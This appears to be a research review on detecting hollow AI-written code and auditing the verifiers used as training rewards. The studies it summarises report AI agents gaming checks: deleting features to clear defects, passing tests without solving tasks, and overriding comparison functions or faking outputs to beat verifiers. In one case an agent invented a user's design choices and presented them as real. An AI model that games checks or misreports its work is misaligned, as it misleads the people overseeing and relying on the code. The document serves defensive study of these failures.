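When a check finds a real problem, a team will often ask an agent to fix it. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) tested what happens next by planting 31 defects in 25 pull requests to open-source projects and adding 5 pull requests without defects. Most of the defects broke a project's own rules, for example by adding a command without its required test, so the results apply only indirectly to hollow code.

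Nine free analysis tools with standard settings, including Semgrep, SonarQube and Pylint, together found 8 of the 31 defects. The Rust compiler and its linter found 6 of those 8. CodeAssure, a commercial checker, found all 31, but it had each project's rules, including the types of rule that the planted defects broke. Wynter works for the company that makes CodeAssure. The comparison mainly shows the value of writing down a project's rules. Similarly, no general scanner comes with the rule that express delivery should double the price.

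Claude Code then tried to fix each pull request, using three Claude models of different sizes. It worked alone, with CodeAssure's findings, or with the findings and a warning if it deleted a file that the pull request had added. The table shows the share of 125 runs in which the agent repaired every defect with code that compiled and kept the feature, and the share in which it cleared the defects by removing such a file or the feature itself:

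| Model | Alone: repaired | Alone: removed | Findings: repaired | Findings: removed | Findings and warning: repaired | Findings and warning: removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 10% | 54% | 15% | 69% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 25% | 70% | 23% | 90% | 2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 35% | 85% | 14% | 93% | 0% |

Every model did better with the findings, but without the warning the agents still often removed the feature. If success had required only that the defects were gone, Fable's success rate when working alone would have been 80% instead of 45%.

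The warning covered only files that an agent deleted or, in most cases, emptied. Wynter inspected 851 apparent repairs from all the experiments and found that 21 kept a Python file but deleted the new behaviour inside it, and 4 were stubs. Because a repair can create new hollow code, the build server should repeat the whole sequence after each repair. It should also list any functions the repair removed, so that a person can check whether the specification required them.

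An agent may also treat a list of findings as complete. In one pull request, four calls to a function were broken but CodeAssure reported only one. Haiku fixed only the reported call in four of five runs, although it had repaired the defect every time when working alone. The agent can also be instructed to look for related problems.

When agents working alone were asked to find and fix problems in the 5 pull requests without defects, they made unnecessary code edits in 64% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, and Fable removed the feature in another 20% of its runs. Agents that received CodeAssure's empty list of findings changed nothing. However, they were told only to fix the findings, so the comparison doesn't show that the empty list itself made the difference.

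### A verifier that did not write the code

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, argue that an agent's tests of its own code should not count on their own as evidence that the code is ready for release. In their framework, a builder writes the program and a separate verifier tests it. A person decides beforehand what the evidence must cover, and afterwards whether it is good enough. The verifier should be independent in three ways:

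- **Technical:** It does not see the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests.
- **Managerial:** The builder's system cannot start, configure or stop it.
- **Incentive:** Its objective does not depend on the builder's success.

The verifier first writes tests from the specification without seeing the code, and nobody can change those tests afterwards. It then reads the code and adds more tests, including some to kill surviving mutants. If a test fails, the builder receives the input, the observed behaviour and the requirement that the code broke, but not the test itself. This makes it harder for the builder to write code that merely satisfies the test.

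Sion and April tried this on three small Python services, measuring the tests by how many of 46 planted faults they caught. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times, and the same model acted as verifier in a fresh conversation. The verifier's tests caught 95% of the faults on average, compared with 85% for the builder's own tests. The verifier did better on 11 faults and the builder on 1, and they tied on the other 34.

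In one service, the builder correctly linked each payment request to a user, so repeating the request would not charge the user twice. But the builder never tested what happened when the user logged in again. A planted fault that linked requests to login sessions instead of users passed all of the builder's tests, but the verifier sometimes caught it.

When GPT-5.5 was the verifier, its tests caught 85% of the faults, no more than the builder's tests did. The study used only one model from each company, so it can't separate the effect of using a different company's model from a difference in ability. It does show that a fresh conversation can help even with the same model.

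All 15 programs that the builder wrote were correct, so the study could measure how often a verifier blocks good code but not how often it stops bad code. A rule that blocked a program whenever any of the verifier's tests failed would have stopped 14 of the 15. Much of this came from a bug in the researchers' software, which ran some tests incorrectly, but the rule would still have blocked 8 programs with those tests run properly. Step 6 of the sequence therefore requires a person to confirm a test's expected value before its failure can block a change.

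Writing tests from the specification alone also revealed gaps in it. In 91% of these runs, the verifier raised at least one question about the specification, such as whether a payment request could have an empty identifier. A person should answer such questions, because neither the builder nor the verifier can determine what the customer wants.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read a whole change and doesn't need a separate rule for every kind of problem. EvilGenie's best judges made few mistakes on short contest solutions, but results on longer work are worse.

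*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a set of 517 synthetic records of coding sessions, 268 with a reward hack and 249 without. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the sessions, and three software engineers checked them.

GPT-5.2, the best model, scored 63% when it could compare several sessions and 45% when it judged each one separately. The paper describes the 63% as the share of hacks detected, but its "detection rate" is an F1 score averaged over the hacked and honest sessions, so it also depends on false alarms. Claude Opus 4.5, judging sessions separately, raised no false alarms but found few of the hacks.

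The models often excused a hack because the user in the session had accepted the result. They also tended to make the same mistakes, since three of the best models gave the same verdict in 91% of cases. A second model that reads the same record therefore adds only weak evidence.

Later results are mixed. *BenchShield* (2026) reports a small test in which a model looked for hacks using the task, the agent's record and the outcome. It missed 65% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs, which is worse than guessing. The model had no information from the system that ran and scored the work, and that information often shows whether a suspicious action affected the score.

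*hacktrace* (2026) compared a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a simple classifier that used 22 static features. When agents could edit the tests, the classifier had an AUC of 0.99 and the model 0.67. When the tests were read-only, the model did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.995 against the classifier's 0.97.

Fixed rules are hard to beat on tricks that someone has already described. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) had a small agent process delivery orders and scored it on the share it marked complete. The agent could raise its score by removing unfinished orders from the list or marking them complete without doing the work. Two rules caught all 14 attempts at these tricks and wrongly flagged 1 of 35 honest failures. In the main test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also flagged 1 honest failure but caught only 9 of the 14 attempts.

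Both the rules and Gemini failed on a trick that neither the rules nor the instructions named. In 25 scripted runs, the agent raised the share of completed orders by adding easy orders from outside the task. Gemini flagged none of them, although most of its explanations mentioned the extra orders. A smaller model flagged all 25, but its explanations were false, for example that the agent had removed required orders. A reviewer therefore can't rely on such explanations even when the model is right to flag a run.

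The information given to a model can also sway its judgement. Hu and colleagues found that most model reviewers accepted more hacks when they were told the code had passed its tests. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that explanatory text around the code can mislead judges. It is therefore safer to hide the test results and the author's explanation from the model at first.

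A model reviewer is most useful when it suggests an input that should make the code fail. The build server can then run the code on that input, and a person can check the expected result against the specification. The model's approval should not cancel an alarm from another check.

### Checking what the agent says it finished

The agent's report is part of the final review, although, as Yang and colleagues found, such reports often contain false or unsupported claims.

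Severe cases are less common. In an analysis of 8,600 real coding sessions, a language-model judge found severe overstatement in about 2%. It counted a case as severe if the agent's conduct was blatant or the consequences were serious, such as untested code going into use. The figure may be too low, because the judge required strong evidence and could easily miss what an agent left out of its report.

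In one severe case, an agent was supposed to ask the user a series of questions about a design, but the tool for asking them was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented the user's choices, saved them in a file and presented them as the user's decisions. In a milder case, an agent reported that it had verified a new link on a web page, although it couldn't log in to see the page. It did have good reason to expect the link to be there.

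A reviewer can check an agent's report by looking for the command and output behind each claim. The claim "all tests pass" requires a run of the full test suite after the last edit. If the agent ran only some of the tests, or never read the results, the reviewer should treat the claim as unverified. A general warning such as "let me know if you hit issues" doesn't show the user which check is missing.

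The build server can make this easier by attaching its own results to each change. The reviewer then needs the agent's report mainly for things the server can't test, such as why the agent left out a feature or how it interpreted an unclear requirement.

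## Using the checks as a reward in training

Reviewers can use these checks to find hollow code after an agent has written it. Companies that train models can also use them during training to change the code and tests a model learns to write.

In reinforcement learning with a verifier, a model writes several answers to the same task, and the verifier gives each one a reward, often 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. In the simplest version of a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for that task. If two of eight answers pass, the average is 0.25, so those two have an advantage of 0.75 and the other six have an advantage of -0.25. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely,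 in proportion to its size. An answer that passes the tests without doing the work gets the same advantage as a correct one.

Developers can use the checks to reward a model for writing good tests, to find weak tests before using them to compute rewards, or to penalise hollow code in the model's answers.

### Credit only for newly killed mutants

Rewarding a model for the mutation score of the tests it writes is simple, but it doesn't discourage redundant tests. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *MIST-RL* that when CodeRM-8B, a model built for writing tests, wrote 20 tests per problem, the first five typically accounted for over 85% of the final mutation score.

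Their training method, also called MIST-RL, gives a test credit only for mutants that no earlier test killed. If test A runs first and kills mutants 1 to 3, it earns credit for all three. If test B then kills mutants 2 to 4, it earns credit only for mutant 4. A third test that kills only mutants 2 and 3 earns no credit.

In general, let *M*ₜ be the set of mutants that test number *t* kills, and *H*ₜ₋₁ the set that earlier tests have already killed. The credit is

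Δₜ = sum of the weights *w*ₘ of all mutants *m* that are in *M*ₜ but not in *H*ₜ₋₁

where mutants in more complex code have larger weights. The reward *r*ₜ for the test then depends on what happened:

| Result of the test | Reward *r*ₜ |
|---|---|
| It fails on the original function or doesn't run | A fixed penalty |
| It passes but kills no new mutant | −0.5 × e^(*t*/10) |
| It passes and kills at least one new mutant | α × *Q*ₜ + β × Δₜ |

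*Q*ₜ rates the form of the assertions, scoring exact comparisons higher than vague ones. Because α is only 0.05, the mutants affect the reward far more. The penalty for a useless test grows from 0.55 for the first test to 1.36 for the tenth. The reward for the whole suite is the sum of the *r*ₜ values divided by the square root of the number of tests.

The paper gives β as 3 in one place and 1 in another. With β = 3, equal weights of 1 and no quality term, A scores 9, B scores 3 and the third test scores −0.67. A suite of all three scores 6.5, and a suite of A and B scores 8.5. A alone scores 9, so dividing by the square root of the number of tests can lower a suite's score when a useful test is added. The three suites rank in the same order with β = 1.

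Zhu and colleagues trained CodeRM-8B with this reward and compared it with the original and with a larger general model. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are versions of the two collections of short Python problems with more tests, and DS-1000 contains data-science problems. The table shows the share of mutants killed:

| Benchmark | CodeRM-8B | Qwen3-14B | CodeRM-8B after MIST-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 46% | 59% | 74% |
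| MBPP+ | 61% | 67% | 70% |
| DS-1000 | 49% | 53% | 58% |

The trained model also wrote fewer tests than the original, 6.1 per HumanEval+ problem instead of 7.6. Without the rule that only new kills count, its HumanEval+ score fell from 74% to 65%. Without the penalty for useless tests, it wrote 14.2 tests per problem. The paper doesn't name the training problems, so some may overlap with the benchmarks.

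The reward can teach a model to choose test inputs that expose a particular mutant. In one example, the function under test checks whether rotating a list can sort it, and a mutant skips the rotation by one place. CodeRM's test used `[3, 4, 5, 1, 2]`, which needs a longer rotation, so the mutant survived. The trained model's test used `[2, 1]`, which needs a rotation by one place, so it caught the mutant.

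The gain was much smaller when the researchers used the tests to choose correct code. For each HumanEval+ problem, another model wrote ten solutions, and the researchers chose the one that passed the most generated test suites. The chosen solution was correct for 48.8% of problems with MIST-RL's tests and 45.7% with CodeRM's, compared with about 22.5% for a random choice. One possible reason is that the test-writing model based each suite on one of the ten solutions, most of which were wrong.

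### Rewarding a concise suite

With MIST-RL, a model writes one test at a time. Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026), in *Ockhamareto*, have it write the whole suite at once and judge the suite as well as its parts. Their reward, for which the model writes eight suites per function, has three components:

1. **Quality.** This is 0.2 times the share of tests that pass on the original function, plus 0.8 times the mutation score.
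2. **A bonus for conciseness.** A suite gets this unless another suite for the same function is at least as good in both quality and size, and better in one of them. The bonus is 0.15, plus up to 0.15 more for having fewer tests.
3. **Credit for each test.** The program takes the share of mutants that each test was the first to kill, subtracts the average for the suite and multiplies the result by 0.5. It adds this to the training signal for the text of that test.

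Suppose one suite has a quality of 0.8 with three tests, another has 0.7 with four tests, and a third has 0.6 with one test. The four-test suite gets no bonus because the three-test suite is both better and shorter. The other two suites each get a bonus, and the one-test suite gets the larger one.

For example, in a suite of two tests with four mutants, test A might be the first to kill three mutants and test B the first to kill the fourth. Their shares are three quarters and one quarter, and the average is one half, so A's text gets +0.125 and B's gets −0.125. B loses credit even though it killed a new mutant, because this component compares the tests within a suite. B's text also shares the advantage of the whole suite, so training can still favour it.

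Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes on about 10,500 Python functions from real repositories. For comparison, they also trained the smallest one, with 4 billion parameters, using their own version of MIST-RL on the same functions. The results below are for that model and count at most five tests per suite. A test is correct if it passes on the reference solution:

| Benchmark | Faults caught: MIST-RL | Faults caught: Ockhamareto | Correct tests: MIST-RL | Correct tests: Ockhamareto |
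|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnLeakedTestBench | 31% | 50% | 73% | 69% |
| HumanEval+ | 75% | 82% | 97% | 95% |
| MBPP+ | 64% | 68% | 93% | 94% |
| CodeContests | 32% | 45% | 64% | 62% |
| TestGenEval-Lite | 18% | 23% | 85% | 58% |

The CodeContests result is the best evidence that the method catches real faults, because its faults are wrong solutions that people submitted to programming contests, while the faults in the other results are mutants. Ockhamareto also needed fewer tests, averaging 2.6 on UnLeakedTestBench compared with 4.7 for MIST-RL. A plain mutation-score reward, without the bonus or the credit for each test, raised the score on that benchmark only from 14.5% for the untrained model to 18.9%.

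However, Ockhamareto's tests were wrong more often on four of the five benchmarks. On TestGenEval-Lite, which uses large projects such as Django, 42% of its tests failed on working code. On UnLeakedTestBench, increasing the trained model's size from 4 to 27 billion parameters raised its mutation score from 50% to 61% but lowered the share of correct tests from 69% to 60%.

A reviewer can discard such tests by running them on code known to work, but a new feature has no such code.

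Both rewards also depend on the original function being correct, so on the hollow shipping function they would be higher for tests that expect 5. Training on reference solutions avoids this problem, but the model is still shown the code being tested and may learn to work out expected values from that code instead of the specification.

### Auditing the tests that supply rewards

When the model writes the program instead, existing tests usually supply the reward. Developers can audit those tests before training by running them on programs known to be wrong and counting how many pass. The wrong programs can be unchanged starting code, stubs, correct solutions with planted faults, or answers from a model told to cheat.

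An answer that does nothing is the easiest to rule out. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep extending their own code, each new requirement has tests that the previous version of the code fails, so an agent that leaves its code unchanged gets no credit for that step.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, used a model to attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The model had to write changes that passed the tests without solving the problem. A second model wrote scripts to run each passing change and the reference fix on the same inputs. A task counted as hackable if a passing change behaved differently from the reference. Some differences are harmless, so the last column counts only those on inputs that the task describes:

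| Attacking model | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input the task describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing any of the reference fix | 32% | 10% |

All three rows use the same tests, so a rate like this depends on the attacker as well as the tests. One successful change to the web framework Django set a database connection's security options only when the file names exactly matched those in the test.

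An attacker can solve the task by accident, so it is important to compare each change with the reference. The first version of the audit, from June 2026, reported a rate of 28.6% for Sonnet 4, but on three of the tasks it counted, the only passing changes were the correct fix. When Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the reference, 28 of its 91 passing changes matched it.

Rajan also checked data that had already been used to train a model. SWE-smith, a public collection, includes 5,016 records of agents' work, all kept because the final code passed its tests. Rajan ran 873 solutions that differed from the reference fix, and 169 of them (19.4%) gave a different result on a case that the task described. A model judged 60 of the 873 (6.9%) to be wrong, and two other model reviews gave similar results, but no person labelled the solutions. One wrong solution recognised the random seeds in the tests and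 looked up the answers in a table. Another issued login tokens without the security checks.

Repairing weak tests was harder than finding them. Of 105 new tests that a model wrote to block the attacks, 65 (62%) failed on the reference fix. In a run that did not check for such failures, a model judge classified seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

### Mutating and fuzzing the verifier

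Some verifiers check data, such as a table of results from a scientific calculation, instead of code. Rajan audited 40 of these by damaging the correct output in known ways, for example by adding noise, shuffling rows or replacing numbers with missing values. This produced 780 mutated outputs without a language model. Five verifiers accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full reward even when every location in the answer was missing.

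None of the attacking models had found these five weaknesses. An attacker looks for a shortcut to the reward, whereas mutating the output can reveal a field that the verifier never reads, much as the parameter check does.

Fuzzing, or running a program on many generated inputs to find faults, can audit a verifier in a similar way. Ray fuzzed graders of code as well as the graders of tool calls described earlier. One grader ran only the visible tests and accepted a program if it printed the expected answer. It passed 55 of 100 wrong programs. Requiring the function to return the answer cut this to 26, and adding hidden tests cut it to 0.

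Ray then used a simple search in place of training. The search repeatedly tried answers to maths problems and kept those with high rewards. With a faulty grader, the average reward reached 0.97, but only 15% of the answers were correct. With a strict grader, the average reward was 0.76 and 76% of the answers were correct. These were toy problems with a fixed set of possible answers, so the experiment shows how a faulty reward can mislead a search, but not how often this happens in real training.

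### Repairing verifiers automatically

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, automated both the attack and the repair. Their method first moves the verifier to a separate, isolated environment and copies over only the files that the agent was supposed to produce. It then repeats these steps, for up to 15 rounds in the main test:

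1. One model reads the verifier and tries to earn the reward without doing the task.
2. If it succeeds, another model changes the verifier, or the list of files to copy, to block the trick.
3. A review rejects changes that weaken the checks, and known honest solutions must still pass.
4. A model that hasn't seen the verifier attempts the task honestly, and it must pass too.

One task was to fix a bug in Astropy, a library for astronomy. At first, the agent's own test files could replace the real ones. After a repair, the attacking model replaced the function for comparing results with a version that did nothing. In later attacks, it made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests or ended the program early, and each attack led to another repair.

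A relatively small model, GPT-5.6 Luna or Terra, did the repairs, and stronger models then attacked the result. The table shows the success rates of Claude Opus 5 before and after hardening. Terminal Bench and SETA contain command-line tasks, and KernelBench asks for faster programs for graphics processors:

| Benchmark | Cheating without hints | Cheating after reading the verifier | Honest attempts |
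|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench | 70% to 12% | 99% to 63% | 93% to 91% |
| KernelBench | 93% to 0% | 98% to 81% | 99% to 98% |
| SETA | 90% to 35% | 99% to 74% | 95% to 90% |

Isolating the verifier accounted for much of the drop in success rate for an attacker without hints. On KernelBench, isolation alone cut that rate from 93% to 3%. But an attacker that could read the verifier still usually succeeded after all the repairs.

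Steps 3 and 4 were also necessary, because rejecting good work gives the model a false signal too. Without them, the share of honest attempts that passed on Terminal Bench fell to 71%.

Some of the tricks produced hollow software. One SETA task required a virtual display that supported three screen sizes. Agents passed by building empty packages with the right names, starting a process that only looked like the display, or replacing the command that lists screen sizes with a script that printed the three expected lines.

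Zeng and colleagues left the effect on training to future work. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes the auditing in one real training run. The developers audited the tasks beforehand and kept checking them as the model improved. They made 305 corrections across 114 collections of tasks. In one public collection, the project's saved history contained the correct fix, so an agent could copy it. Another lacked the reference programs that 982 of its tasks needed.

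### Penalising hollow code directly

A developer could also lower the reward for answers that contain stubs, dead parameters or removable statements. No published experiment appears to have trained a model this way, so we have to infer the likely drawbacks and errors from what we know about the checks.

The parameter check takes well under a second for a function like `shipping_cost`, since three parameters with 299 trials each need only about 1,800 calls. Mutation testing takes longer. When a model writes tests for a fixed function, the mutants can be made once and reused, which cut Ockhamareto's scoring time from about 110 seconds per suite to 1. A model that writes the function itself produces different code each time, so every answer needs its own mutants. At 110 seconds each, scoring the 256 answers in one of Ockhamareto's training steps would take almost 8 hours of computing, or about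 4 minutes on 128 machines, which is slow but possible.

False penalties are a bigger problem. In human-written projects with unit tests, about one method in ten is pseudo-tested, meaning the tests still pass when its body is removed. This is usually because the tests are weak. If a correct answer has ten functions and each has an independent 10% chance of being pseudo-tested, the chance that at least one is pseudo-tested is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Penalizing an answer for any pseudo-tested function would therefore penalize most correct answers of this size.

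Comparing answers to the same task removes some of these errors. For example, if a delivery company charges a flat rate, every correct pricing function ignores the parcel's weight. A penalty for dead parameters then applies to all the correct answers and doesn't favour one over another. They still score higher than failing answers as long as the penalty is smaller than the reward for passing.

A penalty does more harm when it applies to only some of the correct answers. Suppose four of eight correct answers include a logging function that no test checks. Body removal would flag that function in those four, and training would gradually teach the model to leave logging out. Training could discourage caches and checks for rare bad inputs for the same reason.

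Random sampling can cause uneven penalties too. If a parameter matters in 1% of trials, 299 trials miss its effect about 5% of the time. Testing eight correct answers on separate random inputs then gives a 34% chance that at least one gets an undeserved penalty. Using the same inputs for all eight avoids uneven penalties, because functions that behave identically get the same verdict.

If a reference solution exists, comparing outputs with it is better than penalising dead parameters, because it checks whether the price is right as well as whether the weight affects it. Direct penalties are therefore most useful for tasks without a reference, or for faults that don't change the output, such as functions that nothing calls. They are also safer when limited to what the specification requires, such as `express` affecting the price.

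### How much verifier errors harm training

Repairing tests takes effort, so it matters whether wrong rewards make the trained model worse. The evidence is mixed.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP tasks, changing only the tests used for the reward. One version used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used only the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per task. Zhang ran each version five times, for 400 steps each time, and fixed the main analysis in advance.

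Reward was 8.4 percentage points higher with the weak tests than with the stronger ones. But on 292 other tasks, the model trained on the stronger tests passed only 0.2 points more often than the one trained on the weak tests. The 95% upper limit for this gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point threshold Zhang had set. The weak tests made training look more successful than it was without measurably harming the model.

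The original tests had accepted, and so rewarded, 2,821 answers that the extra tests rejected. An audit of all of them, under rules that a person had approved, found that 48% were wrong programs. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the extra tests or time limits.

Training doesn't seem to have taught the model these mistakes. The share of rewarded answers that failed the stronger tests stayed about the same throughout, and untrained models already made most of the same errors. The share didn't grow over 800 steps in two other small models either, although a modest rise in one of them could have gone undetected.

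Even so, the problem tasks were predictable. Before training, Zhang drew 16 answers per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On tasks with at least one such answer, 46% of the rewards later went to answers that the extra tests rejected, compared with 2% on the others. Repairing the tests for 18 tasks would remove about half of these rewards, though in some of those tasks the extra tests were at fault.

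Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show mathematically how training can make a model worse. Let *p* be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and *q* the share of those that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the share of correct answers is *p*(1 − *q*). Suppose training raises *p* from 50% to 60% while *q* rises from 20% to 40%. The reward goes up, but correct answers fall from 40% to 36%. In general, correctness falls whenever

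*p* × (rate of increase of *q*) > (1 − *q*) × (rate of increase of *p*)

They identify two causes of a rising *q*. First, the more common accepted wrong answers already are, the more they influence each training update. Second, because the same parameters produce all the answers, an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones can favour accepted wrong answers even more than the correct ones. This second effect can also work in the opposite direction, in which case *q* may fall.

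The same paper proves that the training record alone cannot reveal the problem, because the verifier would give the same rewards whether all the accepted answers were correct or some were wrong. Finding the wrong ones requires other information about what is correct, such as held-out tests or a person who checks answers against the specification.

Moya and colleagues showed the danger with a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, that had to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right about those two and wrong about the others. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct, hacked and rejected answers, then trained it with GRPO. Afterwards, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

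The contrast with Zhang's result may depend on whether the same wrong answer works on many tasks. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tested this with a tiny model that multiplied single digits. For each of 64 problems, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. In some runs every problem had its own wrong answer, and in others many or all problems shared the same one. The verifier had the same number of errors in every run.

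Before training, about 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong. After training, this share averaged 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer and 16% when all 64 problems shared one. The model's accuracy was 97% in the first case and 84% in the second. Results varied a lot between runs in the shared case, and at a higher learning rate wrong answers increased in all ten runs.

This happens because one set of parameters handles every problem. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer on one problem but rejects it on the other 63, those rejections teach the model to avoid it, whereas an answer accepted everywhere is reinforced by every problem. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, it made almost no difference whether the problems shared the same wrong answer.

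Li and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, but it fits the other two studies. Zhang's task with the most confirmed wrong answers had 55, all different programs, whereas copying the hint worked on every one of Moya and colleagues' prompts. All three experiments used models far smaller than today's coding agents, and larger models may find more shortcuts that work everywhere.

*Avalon-M1* cites 2025 research in which models that learned reward hacks in real coding environments went on to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage.

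In an audit of a verifier, the number of errors a repair removes is therefore a poor guide to which repairs to make first. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors, and the resulting models differed in accuracy by up to 38 points. Developers should first block tricks that work on many tasks, such as replacing the function that compares results or returning an object that counts as equal to anything.

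### Penalising or discarding flagged answers

When a check flags an answer during training, the developer can give it a low reward or leave it out. Suppose a model writes eight versions of the shipping function. Two are correct, two are hollow but pass the tests, and four fail. With a reward of 1 for passing, the simple version of GRPO gives these advantages:

| What happens to the hollow answers | Each correct answer | Each hollow answer | Each failing answer |
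|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Their reward becomes 0 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Training leaves them out | +0.67 | No effect | −0.33 |

Penalising hollow answers teaches the model to avoid them, while discarding them only stops training from encouraging them. But a penalty does more damage when the check is wrong. If the check also flags one of the two correct answers, a reward of 0 gives that answer an advantage of −0.125, so training pushes the model away from correct code, whereas discarding the answer would only lose a correct example.

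This makes penalties better suited to checks with few false alarms, such as a held-out test whose expected value a person has confirmed. Moya and colleagues tried a form of penalty in their digit task, using audits that showed whether an accepted answer was correct. A plain penalty can also make correct answers less likely, because the same parameters produce correct and incorrect answers. They therefore removed the part of each correction that would have changed how often the verifier accepted answers. When every accepted answer was audited, 97.2% of the model's answers were correct after training, compared with 95.2% when a random quarter were audited and 2.2% without audits. These audits were always right, which can't be guaranteed for any check for hollow code.

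Discarding flagged solutions is the natural choice when a model learns by imitating saved solutions, because this kind of training has no reward to lower. In Rajan's sample of 873 solutions from SWE-smith, 169 differed from the reference on a described case. Of these, 60 were judged wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. Discarding all 169 would have left 704 solutions. Penalizing them instead would have punished more harmless solutions than wrong ones.

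## How a model could satisfy the checks without doing the work

Training favours whatever earns reward, so any difference between what a check measures and what the developer wants is a possible shortcut. An agent that revises its code until a check passes can find the same shortcuts without any training. Researchers have already seen agents store a compiler's answers, loosen mock assertions and delete features to clear a list of defects. Other shortcuts are so far only conjecture:

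| Check | What can pass without real work | Counter-measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stub scan | Long code that achieves nothing | Run the code and check its effects | Observed with a line-count target, conjectured for stub scans |
| Parameter check | Any effect, however meaningless | Compare the effect's direction and size with the specification | Conjectured |
| Body removal and mutation testing | Tests that expect the current output, right or wrong | Take expected values from outside the model | Observed |
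| Mutation testing | Short code with little to mutate | Score a fixed list of required behaviours | Conjectured, though agents have deleted features to satisfy other checks |
| Held-out tests | Shortcuts that work on every tested input | Add tests of a different kind | Observed |

### Tests that protect a fault

A mutation score counts any change that makes a test fail, even a change that would repair a fault. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* measured how often AI-written tests fail when a fault is repaired. The researchers planted faults in 145 accepted pull requests from three Python projects and kept only those that the project's own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the changed lines, seeing the faulty code but not the correct version.

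Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests protected the fault, meaning that they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the opposite and exposed the fault. The researchers then carried the faults and the tests that protected them forward through the project's later changes. In 83% to 91% of cases, the test still protected the fault at the end.

Such tests were common in this experiment even though nobody rewarded Claude for a mutation score. It is unknown whether such a reward would make them more common.

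The counter-measure is an oracle that doesn't depend on the code. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) keeps the inputs of each generated test but asks a model to work out the expected result from the task description. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) tried a similar approach on 10 real Java bugs. Five models wrote oracles from a requirement without seeing any code, and the oracles agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program. However, a person had already turned each bug fix into a clear requirement, which can be the hardest part.

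Tests that check nothing can also raise a mutation score, because a mutant that crashes makes almost any test fail. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) therefore gives credit only when an assertion fails, not when the program crashes. *GRPO with State Mutations* (2026), which trains a model to plan tests for computer hardware, rewards the model for detecting mutants only if its plan first achieves basic functionality.

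### Less code to mutate

A mutation score is the fraction of mutants that the tests kill, so a model can raise it by writing tests that kill more mutants or code that produces fewer. Suppose a correct shipping function has 12 mutants and its tests kill 9, for a score of 75%. A function that contains only `return 5` might have a single mutant, which returns 6. A test that expects 5 kills it, for a score of 100%.

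Excluding mutants in code that no test runs creates a similar gap, because tests could then score better by avoiding difficult code. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) reports one result as 26% of all mutants, but 41% with those mutants excluded.

A fixed list of required behaviours, written before the code, removes this incentive. For the shipping function, the list could include the base charge, the effect of weight, the effect of distance and the doubling for express delivery. A function that always returns 5 then scores one out of four, no matter how few mutants it has.

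A check on such a list can also pass because the thing it was meant to examine is missing. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) describe a bookkeeping check that required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger satisfied both rules. They found 47 defects of this kind in their own checks. The remedy is to check first that the required items exist.

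### Effects of the right size

Code would pass the parameter check if the parcel's weight changed the price by a tiny, arbitrary amount. No published study appears to have found a model doing this, but a reward for having no dead parameters would encourage it.

The specification usually gives the direction of an effect, and often its size. For whole-number weights and distances, the shop's rules imply that:

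- adding 1 kg to a standard parcel raises the price by 1 for each full 100 km
- adding 100 km to a standard delivery raises the price by the weight in kilograms
- changing the distance within the same 100 km leaves the price unchanged
- choosing express delivery doubles the price.

With one confirmed price, such as 5 for a 1 kg standard parcel over 50 km, these rules determine every other price, so code that matches that price and follows the rules on all valid inputs is correct. If the specification gives no exact amounts, it is still worth testing the direction in which prices change. For example, a heavier parcel should never cost less.

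### Code that is long but does nothing

A stub scan flags short or empty bodies, so a model can pass it by adding statements. The students' padded projects show that agents can produce large amounts of unused code when a target rewards length. Static checks are also already used in training rewards. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) includes both a Pylint score and the share of tests passed in its reward. A style score on its own could favour tidy code that does nothing.

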